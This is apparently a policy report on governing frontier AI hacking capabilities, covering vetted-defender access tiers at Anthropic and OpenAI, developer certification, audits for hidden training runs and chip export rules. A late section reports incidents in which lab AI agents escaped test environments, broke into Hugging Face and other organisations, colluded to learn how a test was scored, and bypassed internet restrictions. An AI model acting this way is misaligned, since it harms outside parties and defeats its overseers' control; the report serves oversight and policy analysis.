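A company applying for any tier has to give its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

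Applicants must also attest to security measures, because anyone who steals a vetted account gets its privileges. For Defense Access, these include requiring a second proof of identity at login and replacing API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. Red teams must also run background checks, use devices their organisation controls and limit outgoing network connections.

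Anthropic normally retains users' data to look for misuse, and people review the warnings that its automatic systems raise. Organisations that were already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. A bank has good reasons to want this for its most sensitive code, but misuse would be hard to reconstruct without the data.

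No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The tiers leave its safeguards in other fields unchanged, so a vetted security researcher faces the same limits on biology as before. A version for biology would need different evidence, because a testing firm's accreditation does not show whether a laboratory can handle a pathogen safely.

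Anthropic tested the tiers on ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each one five times. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that with the safeguards for ordinary users, all 50 attempts failed at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards interrupted 46 attempts and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards interrupted none and the model completed 34.

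That is a success rate of 68 per cent. With no safeguards the rate was 67.6 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The safeguards therefore gave no protection against these attacks once a user had Red Team Access, though they are still supposed to block actions such as deploying ransomware. For everything else, safety depends on Anthropic choosing the right users and noticing if they misbehave. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* points out that this evaluation was the company's own, not an independent audit.

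### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Automatic monitors looked for suspicious activity, and the rules prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was shifting from restricting what its models could do to verifying who used them. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

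Individuals could verify their identity on a website, while companies asked their OpenAI representative for access, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. OpenAI said it might limit access when it could see less of what users were doing, such as when they bought the model through another platform.

The checks on individuals include a government ID. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a secret that stays inside a physical device, so a fake login page cannot trick the owner into typing it. Members without one can still use ChatGPT but lose their extra access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026).

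In August OpenAI introduced two levels of access under Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. The levels correspond to two safeguards: a filter outside the model that screens requests, and training that makes the model itself refuse some of them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue removes the filter from the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves its trained refusals in place. Daybreak Red gives users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model trained to refuse less often.

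The trained refusals mattered far more for advanced attacks. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reports a test in which OpenAI asked its own models to do things such as bypass a login or combine several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2 per cent through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. Blue may still help with ordinary defensive work, such as investigating a break-in, which the test did not measure.

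OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, made the question more urgent. OpenAI delayed the model's release in August after it reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November the company began offering a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Customers can use the high-risk tools only from network addresses approved in advance.

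Vetting users does not prevent every accident. In July, OpenAI was testing models with reduced refusals when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's own staff were running the test, so no check on customers would have helped. The company has since trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits its users set. It did so 99.93 per cent of the time on one test, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. GPT-6 Cyber would still fail about seven times in 10,000 attempts at that rate, and an automated system can make that many attempts quickly.

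### What a full system would require

The two companies have already built many of the parts of a vetting system. A complete one would need nine things.

1. Providers sort capabilities into tiers by the harm they could do, so that someone who needs to analyse malware does not also get help attacking a power grid.
2. They publish who is eligible for each tier and the grounds on which they refuse people.
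3. They check who applicants are, who owns them, what work they do and whether they have authority over the systems they want to test.
4. They require strong account security, because criminals who cannot pass the checks have a reason to steal an account from someone who has.
5. They log what trusted users do, review suspicious activity, and protect the logs, which may describe unpatched flaws.
6. They can withdraw access quickly, from one employee as well as from a whole organisation.
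7. A person or company that loses access or never gets it can appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.
8. The rules settle who pays when a vetted user, or a thief using the account, harms somebody else.
9. Providers accept one another's checks where their standards match, and warn one another about users they have removed.

The last three are the least developed. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, but its published rules mention no independent appeal. A security firm that wants to use the programme for its customers must name a company officer who signs off on the service. This makes the officer answerable to Anthropic but does not compensate victims. As for recognition between providers, Anthropic's approval does not even carry over between an organisation's Anthropic accounts.

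If providers accepted each other's vetting decisions, small organisations would avoid repeated paperwork, but mistakes would also spread. If one provider approved a front company, the others would give it access too. Providers could limit the damage by sharing only the basic identity check and assessing each applicant's intended use themselves.

### A hospital applies

A regional hospital in Chile with a four-person security team might suspect that a flaw in its patient-record server would let an outsider read medical files. Anthropic's ordinary models can review the hospital's own code or help it install a known fix, but they may refuse to help prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Defense Access allows that kind of work. NEX Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the October announcement, lists regional hospitals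 among the organisations that can apply.

An administrator submits one application for the whole hospital, with its registration details, their own passport and a description of the team's work. The hospital also attests to its account security. If all goes well, it gets an answer in about two days. It then has to decide who gets access. On Anthropic's Team plan, everyone with an account does, including a doctor who only drafts letters with the model. The more elaborate Enterprise plan lets the hospital restrict access to the four people who need it.

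Next, the hospital wants to simulate a full attack on its network. This requires Red Team Access, but the hospital has no red team, so Anthropic advises that the outside testing firm apply instead. The firm would need evidence such as a recognised accreditation, or at least two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. It would also need separate approval to use the model on a customer's behalf. Anthropic says these reviews are taking longer than its target because of high demand.

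The hospital's location can count too. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody will divert the capability or a government will compel access to it. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The hospital can do little about its country's laws, so a refusal on these grounds would be hard to overturn with better paperwork.

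An applicant that also wants to use OpenAI's models has to submit a second application. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* says OpenAI, too, is tightening access for high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. Yubico sells the hardware keys that the new login rules favour, so it has an interest in those rules.

Approved users can still lose access. During the June order, foreign customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government that did not involve them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy, and propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access. Meanwhile, a hospital would be wise to maintain its other defences.

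### Results so far

Help Net Security reports that Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical severity. The partners' figures come from only 33 reports, and the organisations classified their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

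A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, which did not have the same access restrictions. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the restricted model gave defenders a capability they did not already have.

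Repairs have gone much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated as serious and confirmed that about 90 per cent were real flaws and 62 per cent were as serious as claimed.

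By October, software makers had released more than 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). That is about 7 per cent of the number of flaws reported, though one patch can fix several flaws and some makers may not have announced all their patches. If attackers get similar models within a year, many of the flaws that defenders found first could still be unpatched. Money and staff for patching may then do more good than admitting another hundred organisations to the programme.

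OpenAI has published fewer results from vetted customers. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Reports differ on their work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Business Today says the model helped develop working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, while The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, describes 948 "potential issues" for which OpenAI had prepared patches at a cost of $1.2 million. The model is clearly powerful either way, but OpenAI's own researchers did this work, so it doesn't show how well the company picks its customers.

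The numbers of applicants wrongly refused and approved users caught abusing their access would be a better guide to whether the companies' vetting works than a count of flaws, which measures neither. A low number of detected abuses could still mean either that users were honest or that the monitoring was poor.

### Who chooses the trusted

The main complaint about these schemes is that private companies decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. RUSI's commentary accepts that there are good reasons for tiers but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. It adds that some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had received. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.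 Large companies are likely to be better at lobbying than regional hospitals.

Critics also have reason to doubt the companies' motives, because restricting a dangerous model advertises how powerful it is. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some public warnings about AI and hacking are part of the marketing that helps companies raise money. However, the independent tests of Mythos Preview's hacking ability and the flaws that Mozilla fixed make it hard to dismiss the danger as publicity.

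Anthropic replies that the alternatives were worse. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On that view, a general release would have helped attackers, and waiting for governments or standards bodies to agree on criteria would have taken time that defenders needed. Both companies say they want to give as many defenders access as they safely can.

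Anthropic's October rules address part of the criticism in RUSI's June commentary. They specify the evidence each tier requires and list reasons for refusal. Some of those reasons are still vague, such as the risk that access "could be compelled", and Anthropic interprets them itself. RUSI's question about recourse still applies.

Other critics think the schemes are too strict. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own figure of 2 per cent supports them on advanced testing. The company can answer that Daybreak Red exists for that work, but it helps only researchers who are granted access.

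The schemes are still small. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in June, and OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. A company cannot examine that many applicants as closely as it examined its first fifty partners. It would have to automate the checks, rely on other institutions to do them, or offer most people only finished results such as patches. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a version of the last approach, in which security firms build the models into products their customers already use.

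In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. In December the company was still deciding on applications itself, together with the US government for the highest tier.

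## The case for certifying developers, and how certification could be checked

Vetting customers does not stop a developer from storing its weights on a badly protected server or releasing a model without testing it, so advocates of certification would examine the developer. They argue that if a company can show that its weights are hard to steal, that it tests its models for dangerous abilities and that it reports its accidents, the government can let it build and sell freely and need not ration hardware.

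Limiting chips slows careful and careless companies alike, because chips are equally useful to both, whereas a certifier could tell them apart. The certifier would also have few companies to watch, because only a handful can afford to train the strongest models. Certification could also improve how those companies behave, which an export ban is not designed to do.

The weakness of certification is that it binds only companies that want it. Moonshot AI in Beijing, for example, has little reason to apply to an American certifier. Any scheme therefore has to offer developers something they need. The main proposals variously offer protection from lawsuits, permission to release a model, or access to chips.

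### Private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed that private bodies certify developers under government supervision. He did so partly because he doubted that governments could manage AI through hardware. He accepted that the export controls had worked reasonably well against China until then, but he had four objections to relying on them.

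- They push China to build its own chip industry. Once it succeeds, which Ball considers inevitable, the controls lose their force.
- They keep growing. Washington began with a narrow ban in 2022, and within about two years it was trying to regulate large data centres all over the world to stop chips leaking through.
- They can deny an adversary the wide use of AI across its economy, but probably not a single strong model. If that model is a weapon, the controls fail where it matters most.
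- They make little sense at home, where no government wants to starve its own economy of computing power. Chips that monitored what they were running would have a security hole by law. Ball points out that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through access that the law required for police wiretaps.

The first objection may take years to matter, because Chinese developers still prefer Western chips. The second still holds, since the November 2026 rule applies to data centres anywhere.

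Under Ball's plan, a legislature would create a commission to license the private certifiers. Each certifier would publish its safety and security standards, and a developer could choose a certifier and submit to an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, over harm that users did with its models. If a criminal used a certified company's flaw-finding model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the company. The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

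Ball defends this bargain by comparing AI with the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also worries that without such protection, juries with no expertise would set the first real safety standards, one unusual case at a time. But the protection could leave the hospital uncompensated, because its attacker may be abroad and penniless. As a compromise, Ball suggests limiting the protection to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Such a limit seems wise, because certification matters most for preventing the largest disasters.

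Competition among certifiers is supposed to keep costs down and encourage better methods of inspection, but it also tempts developers to choose the most lenient certifier. To counter this, Ball proposes that when the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer it certified loses its protection. A careful company would then avoid a lax certifier with reckless clients. But the penalty is so heavy that officials might hesitate to use it. Closing down a certifier that had certified three leading developers would expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

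The idea has reached Congress in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House bill. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the bill builds on a model of "independent verification organizations" developed at Fathom, a group where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. The article's author also works at Fathom and so has a stake in the bill, but fairly complains that the public depends almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal about their models.

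### Government licences and an international certificate

A government could certify developers itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system might grow in stages. At first, companies would have to notify the government before a very large training run. Later, they would have to submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, and a regulator could refuse permission, as regulators already can for rocket launches and some biological experiments. After training, the model would have to pass independent tests before the company could release it.

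Unlike Ball's certifiers, a regulator can compel companies that would never volunteer. Ball objects that every profession AI threatens would lobby a single powerful regulator. Lawyers or doctors, for example, might seek a rule that one of them must review whatever a model produces in their field. He also doubts that Congress would pay for the work, since it has left BIS short of money and dependent on old computer systems even though both parties support the chip controls.

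Belfield's international plan uses chips to reward countries for regulating AI developers. It borrows from a nuclear treaty that bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards. An international AI agency would set standards for regulating developers and check that countries met them. States that make advanced chips, or the machinery to produce them, would then sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met the standards. Belfield thinks the agency's influence would last because chips become outdated quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agency for long.

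This plan keeps export controls but lets countries earn exemption from them. Belfield acknowledged that it would encourage smuggling and that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent having to qualify, and he thought China would probably stay outside the agency. The plan also depends on governments wanting foreign chips badly enough to accept inspectors, but in 2026 Beijing kept out H200s that Washington was willing to sell without requiring inspections. It would also be slow. The nuclear agency took more than a decade from its founding to agree on its model rules for inspections.

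### The voluntary framework in the United States

The United States has so far avoided a formal licence. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

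Under the executive order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with them to choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

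The administration finished the detailed framework in early August, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that it states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

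The secrecy favours large companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that most of the companies that have read the framework are large, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic said that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered.

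Publishing the test questions would help developers train their models to pass and might show adversaries which methods of attack worry the NSA. But the NSA could keep the questions secret and still publish what the tests cover, the pass mark and the procedure for appeals, as an examination board can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, should check the assessments, and that the standards agency NIST should publish the criteria for partners.

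Adam Conner goes further in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), arguing that a company that has seen how the administration dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI will treat its next request as an order. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

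Conner's think tank regularly opposes the administration, but Ball reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. He added that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval. Just Security published the opposing view, that the administration could not lawfully impose a licence without authority from Congress and that the courts would quickly stop it if it tried. Both views can be right, because a court can strike down a formal requirement but never hears the case if the company agrees to what the government asks.

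Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to attach conditions, including public disclosure and court review, because a secret process could give one political party early access to a model or hold back a favoured company's competitor. A published licence would be formally stricter than the current framework, but a developer refused one would know why and could challenge the decision.

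On 29 September the White House added a second voluntary arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised to do four things:

1. Monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
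2. Set up an internal team to make sure this monitoring works.
3. Hire an independent outside auditor to assess it.
4. Have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

The Accord has no legal force. It suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to put the commitments into law.

CNA (2026) reported that the White House announced the first dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. If each company writes its own standards, all six could pass their audits while meeting different requirements.

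The signatories also plan to meet regularly to establish standards, which could solve that problem but expose them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Ball had warned that developers would need an intermediary because of this risk. Meanwhile, some states are making parts of the system compulsory. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors.

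### Checking what a developer claims

An auditor's certification is useful only if the auditor can verify the developer's claims, and some claims are much easier to verify than others.

The security of a developer's model weights is among the easier things to check. Auditors can try to break in, review who can copy the files and look through records of large transfers. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level. That judgement is now old, but it shows that a company can build some of the world's best models without protecting them well.

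Passing a penetration test shows that one team of attackers failed with the time and tools it had. A certifier can use that result to vouch for a developer's defenses, but it can't rule out that someone has already copied the model, because copying leaves the original in place and a skilled thief erases the traces.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder to judge. A test can show that a model is able to write a working attack, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or stopped too early. Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards, because testing one trained to refuse, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, reveals little about what the company could build. A result applies only to the subject tested. Executive Order 14409 covers hacking, so a model that passed could still give dangerous help with biology.

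Outside testers would learn more if they worked inside the company throughout development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such "embedded" evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see models the company uses internally and never releases. They would still depend on the company for access, so a certifier should insist that the company cannot remove them or block their reports merely because it dislikes their findings.

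The certifier also needs to know that the model on sale is the one the evaluators tested. This problem is mostly solved in principle. A standard calculation called a cryptographic hash turns the files containing the model's weights into a short fingerprint, and changing a single number in the files gives a completely different one. The evaluators record the fingerprint of the model they tested. The chips that serve customers could then sign a record of the fingerprint of whatever they load. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses signed hardware records of this general kind, including records of when a developer has deployed a model.

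Matching fingerprints would prove that the weights are identical, but a model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. Daybreak Blue is GPT-5.6 Sol with an outside filter removed, so the weights could match while the customer got a less restricted product. The certifier would also have to record the filters, instructions and tools. Ball adds that developers update their models almost weekly. A certifier could not repeat months of testing for each update, so it would have to decide which changes were small enough to approve without it. This is one reason Ball would certify the whole company and its procedures rather than each model.

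### Looking for hidden training

A developer could pass all these checks and secretly train another model that nobody had tested. It might do this to avoid delays, or to build something for a customer it doesn't want to name. Its own logs would be poor evidence, since it could leave the secret training run out of them.

An auditor could compare the work a company declares with the work its chips are able to do. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and gets 40 per cent of their top speed. There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year, so its annual capacity is:

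100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations

Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-5 is about 5 per cent of that, so the auditor would have to account for more than 95 per cent of the computing power to rule out a hidden run of that size. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is less than half of one per cent, and a run that small could easily go unnoticed among failed experiments and repairs.

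Random checks are more sensitive. If a fraction *f* of the chips is doing undeclared work, and the auditor examines *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Training a model like GPT-5 in three months would take about 21,000 of the 100,000 chips. Twenty random chip checks during that time would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Training Kimi K2.5 would take only about 1,900 chips, but an inspector could do 160 checks in a few days and still have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

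These figures depend on a check revealing what the chip is doing, which is difficult without exposing the company's secrets. Belfield describes one proposal in which the auditor sends a chip a mathematical challenge. A late reply may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared job, but it reveals nothing else about that job. This works for chips that are supposed to be idle, but most chips in a busy data centre are not. A chip generating answers for customers also looks much like one generating answers to train another model.

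O'Gara and colleagues suggest having the hardware produce more of the evidence. A secure meter could count a chip's operations, and encrypted connections could show which chips had worked together, since large training runs need many chips in constant communication. The chip would sign the records so that the developer could not edit them undetected. But they list unsolved problems. A government that physically held the chips might tamper with the meter, and the records could reveal trade secrets. New features also take years to reach data centres, and existing chips would lack them.

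Even with perfect meters, the 160 random checks would miss any chip that was not on the auditor's list, such as one that a developer had rented through a foreign subsidiary or bought from a smuggler. To say that a company has no hidden training run, a certifier needs a reasonably complete account of the chips the company owns or rents and the work they do.

A certifier can't rely only on information from the developer. Belfield proposes a registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, which could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Random inspections would check that the chips were where the registry listed them, and location checks could help. Data-centre operators would report large computing jobs and who ordered them. Exporters and cloud companies are starting to keep some of these records for BIS, so a certifier might be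 able to use them without building a second system.

Certifying developers therefore depends partly on hardware governance, but a government could register every chip without limiting how many anyone could buy. A registry also avoids the most serious part of Ball's objection to monitoring chips, because a list of owners requires no hidden access to the machines. However, it would not satisfy governments that want to keep chips from an adversary. O'Gara and colleagues think officials might need extremely high confidence in hardware monitoring before they relaxed existing export controls. They think good monitoring is more likely to help stop the controls from spreading to more countries.

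### When laboratories' own agents broke into other systems

Developers also have to report their accidents, but a 2026 incident showed that they may be slow to notice them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A reporting rule could not have made OpenAI disclose its role sooner, because the company did not know about it.

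The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack served mainly to find out how the security test was scored. OpenAI's records let outsiders reconstruct much of what had happened, but did not stop the attack at the time.

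Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The company reported a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This was far less serious than breaking into another company, but it happened after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its controls.

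If governments granted trusted-developer status based on reputation, OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the first to get it. They have large safety teams, publish detailed reports on their models, and now decide which hospitals and security firms may use dangerous tools. But outsiders could not tell from either company's reputation whether its test environments were sealed. Anthropic now requires red teams that use its models to limit outgoing network connections, and a certifier should hold the company's own tests to at least that standard.

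The incidents also show a gap in the June framework. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a government preview shortly before release would not have prevented the attack. The Accord addresses this gap better because it covers models during training and mentions unintended access to other systems. Ball's plan would leave developers liable for accidents like these. He had given the example of a model that escapes from an OpenAI test and harms outsiders, and said the company could and probably should be sued.

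The two companies deserve some credit for publishing embarrassing facts, and OpenAI let METR investigate. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have safer models, or it may have looked less carefully.

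If a certifier withdrew a company's status after every reported accident, developers would report fewer accidents. It would do better to be lenient when a company promptly reports a first failure, and to suspend companies that conceal or repeat incidents. The certifier could also test containment directly by checking, before each risky experiment, whether an agent can reach the outside world. The auditors that the six companies are due to hire by the end of December could start with these checks, because finding an open connection doesn't require agreed standards.

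## The case for selling chips only to trusted buyers

A certifier that wants a complete account of a developer's chips has to include rented chips, which may belong to a data centre on another continent. Some supporters of export controls would make the data centre's operator responsible. The government would still control chip exports, but it would decide who can buy chips based on how buyers behave. An operator could buy large numbers of chips if it guarded its hardware, checked its customers and accepted inspections, but none if it refused, even in a friendly country.

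A rule based only on destination turns away honest buyers in some countries, who may then go to Huawei, and doesn't stop a dishonest buyer in an approved country from renting its chips to anyone. Vetting the users of hosted models doesn't stop someone from renting chips directly and running an open-weight model on them. Far fewer companies buy AI chips by the thousand than use AI models, so officials could examine each chip buyer more closely than they could each model user. They would also keep some influence after the sale, because chips go out of date within a few years and BIS could refuse the next generation to an operator that had broken its promises.

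Selling chips only to trusted buyers could, in theory, let allies buy American chips while preventing adversaries from renting them. But the seller then has to spend years monitoring what happens inside someone else's data centre.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS has long let some foreign companies apply for validated end user status, which allows them to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) opened the status to data centres in specified countries. Three months later the AI Diffusion Rule built a worldwide system around it.

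Under the Diffusion Rule, every export of an AI chip would have needed a licence in principle, but how hard it was to get depended on the destination. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips under an exception, without applying. For many other countries, BIS would presume approval until the country reached a cap, and for the most sensitive ones it would presume denial. Small orders were exempt from the caps, so any one recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

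The rule created two kinds of validated data centre status, either of which spared a trusted operator from applying for a licence for each shipment. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get "universal" status and build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country elsewhere. A cloud company with 100,000 chips could therefore have installed at most 7,000 in Malaysia. Companies from other countries could apply for "national" status, which covered specified locations up to a specified size.

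To qualify for the status, an operator needed a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centres, or a credible plan to meet them, according to a copy of the conditions on CustomsMobile. It also had to show that it obeyed US export law and respected human rights. The operator, its parents and its subsidiaries could have no ties to foreign military or military-intelligence users.

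The control on model weights supported the limits on chips, because a buyer without enough chips to train a model might otherwise import a trained one. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* applied the control only to advanced closed-weight models.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was dropping the rule because it stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The diplomatic complaint is understandable, because Poland and Portugal are NATO members but were not among the eighteen allies, so a Polish cloud company would have faced limits that a German competitor did not. Since BIS never enforced the rule, nobody knows whether the caps would have reduced smuggling or only inconvenienced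 honest buyers.

BIS did not replace the AI Diffusion Rule for eighteen months. In the meantime it relied largely on older controls and warnings. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that exporters were to treat a data centre's plan to use their chips to train models for Chinese companies as a red flag. If such a model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, a foreign company that trained it risked being added to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

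### Easier terms for safer chips

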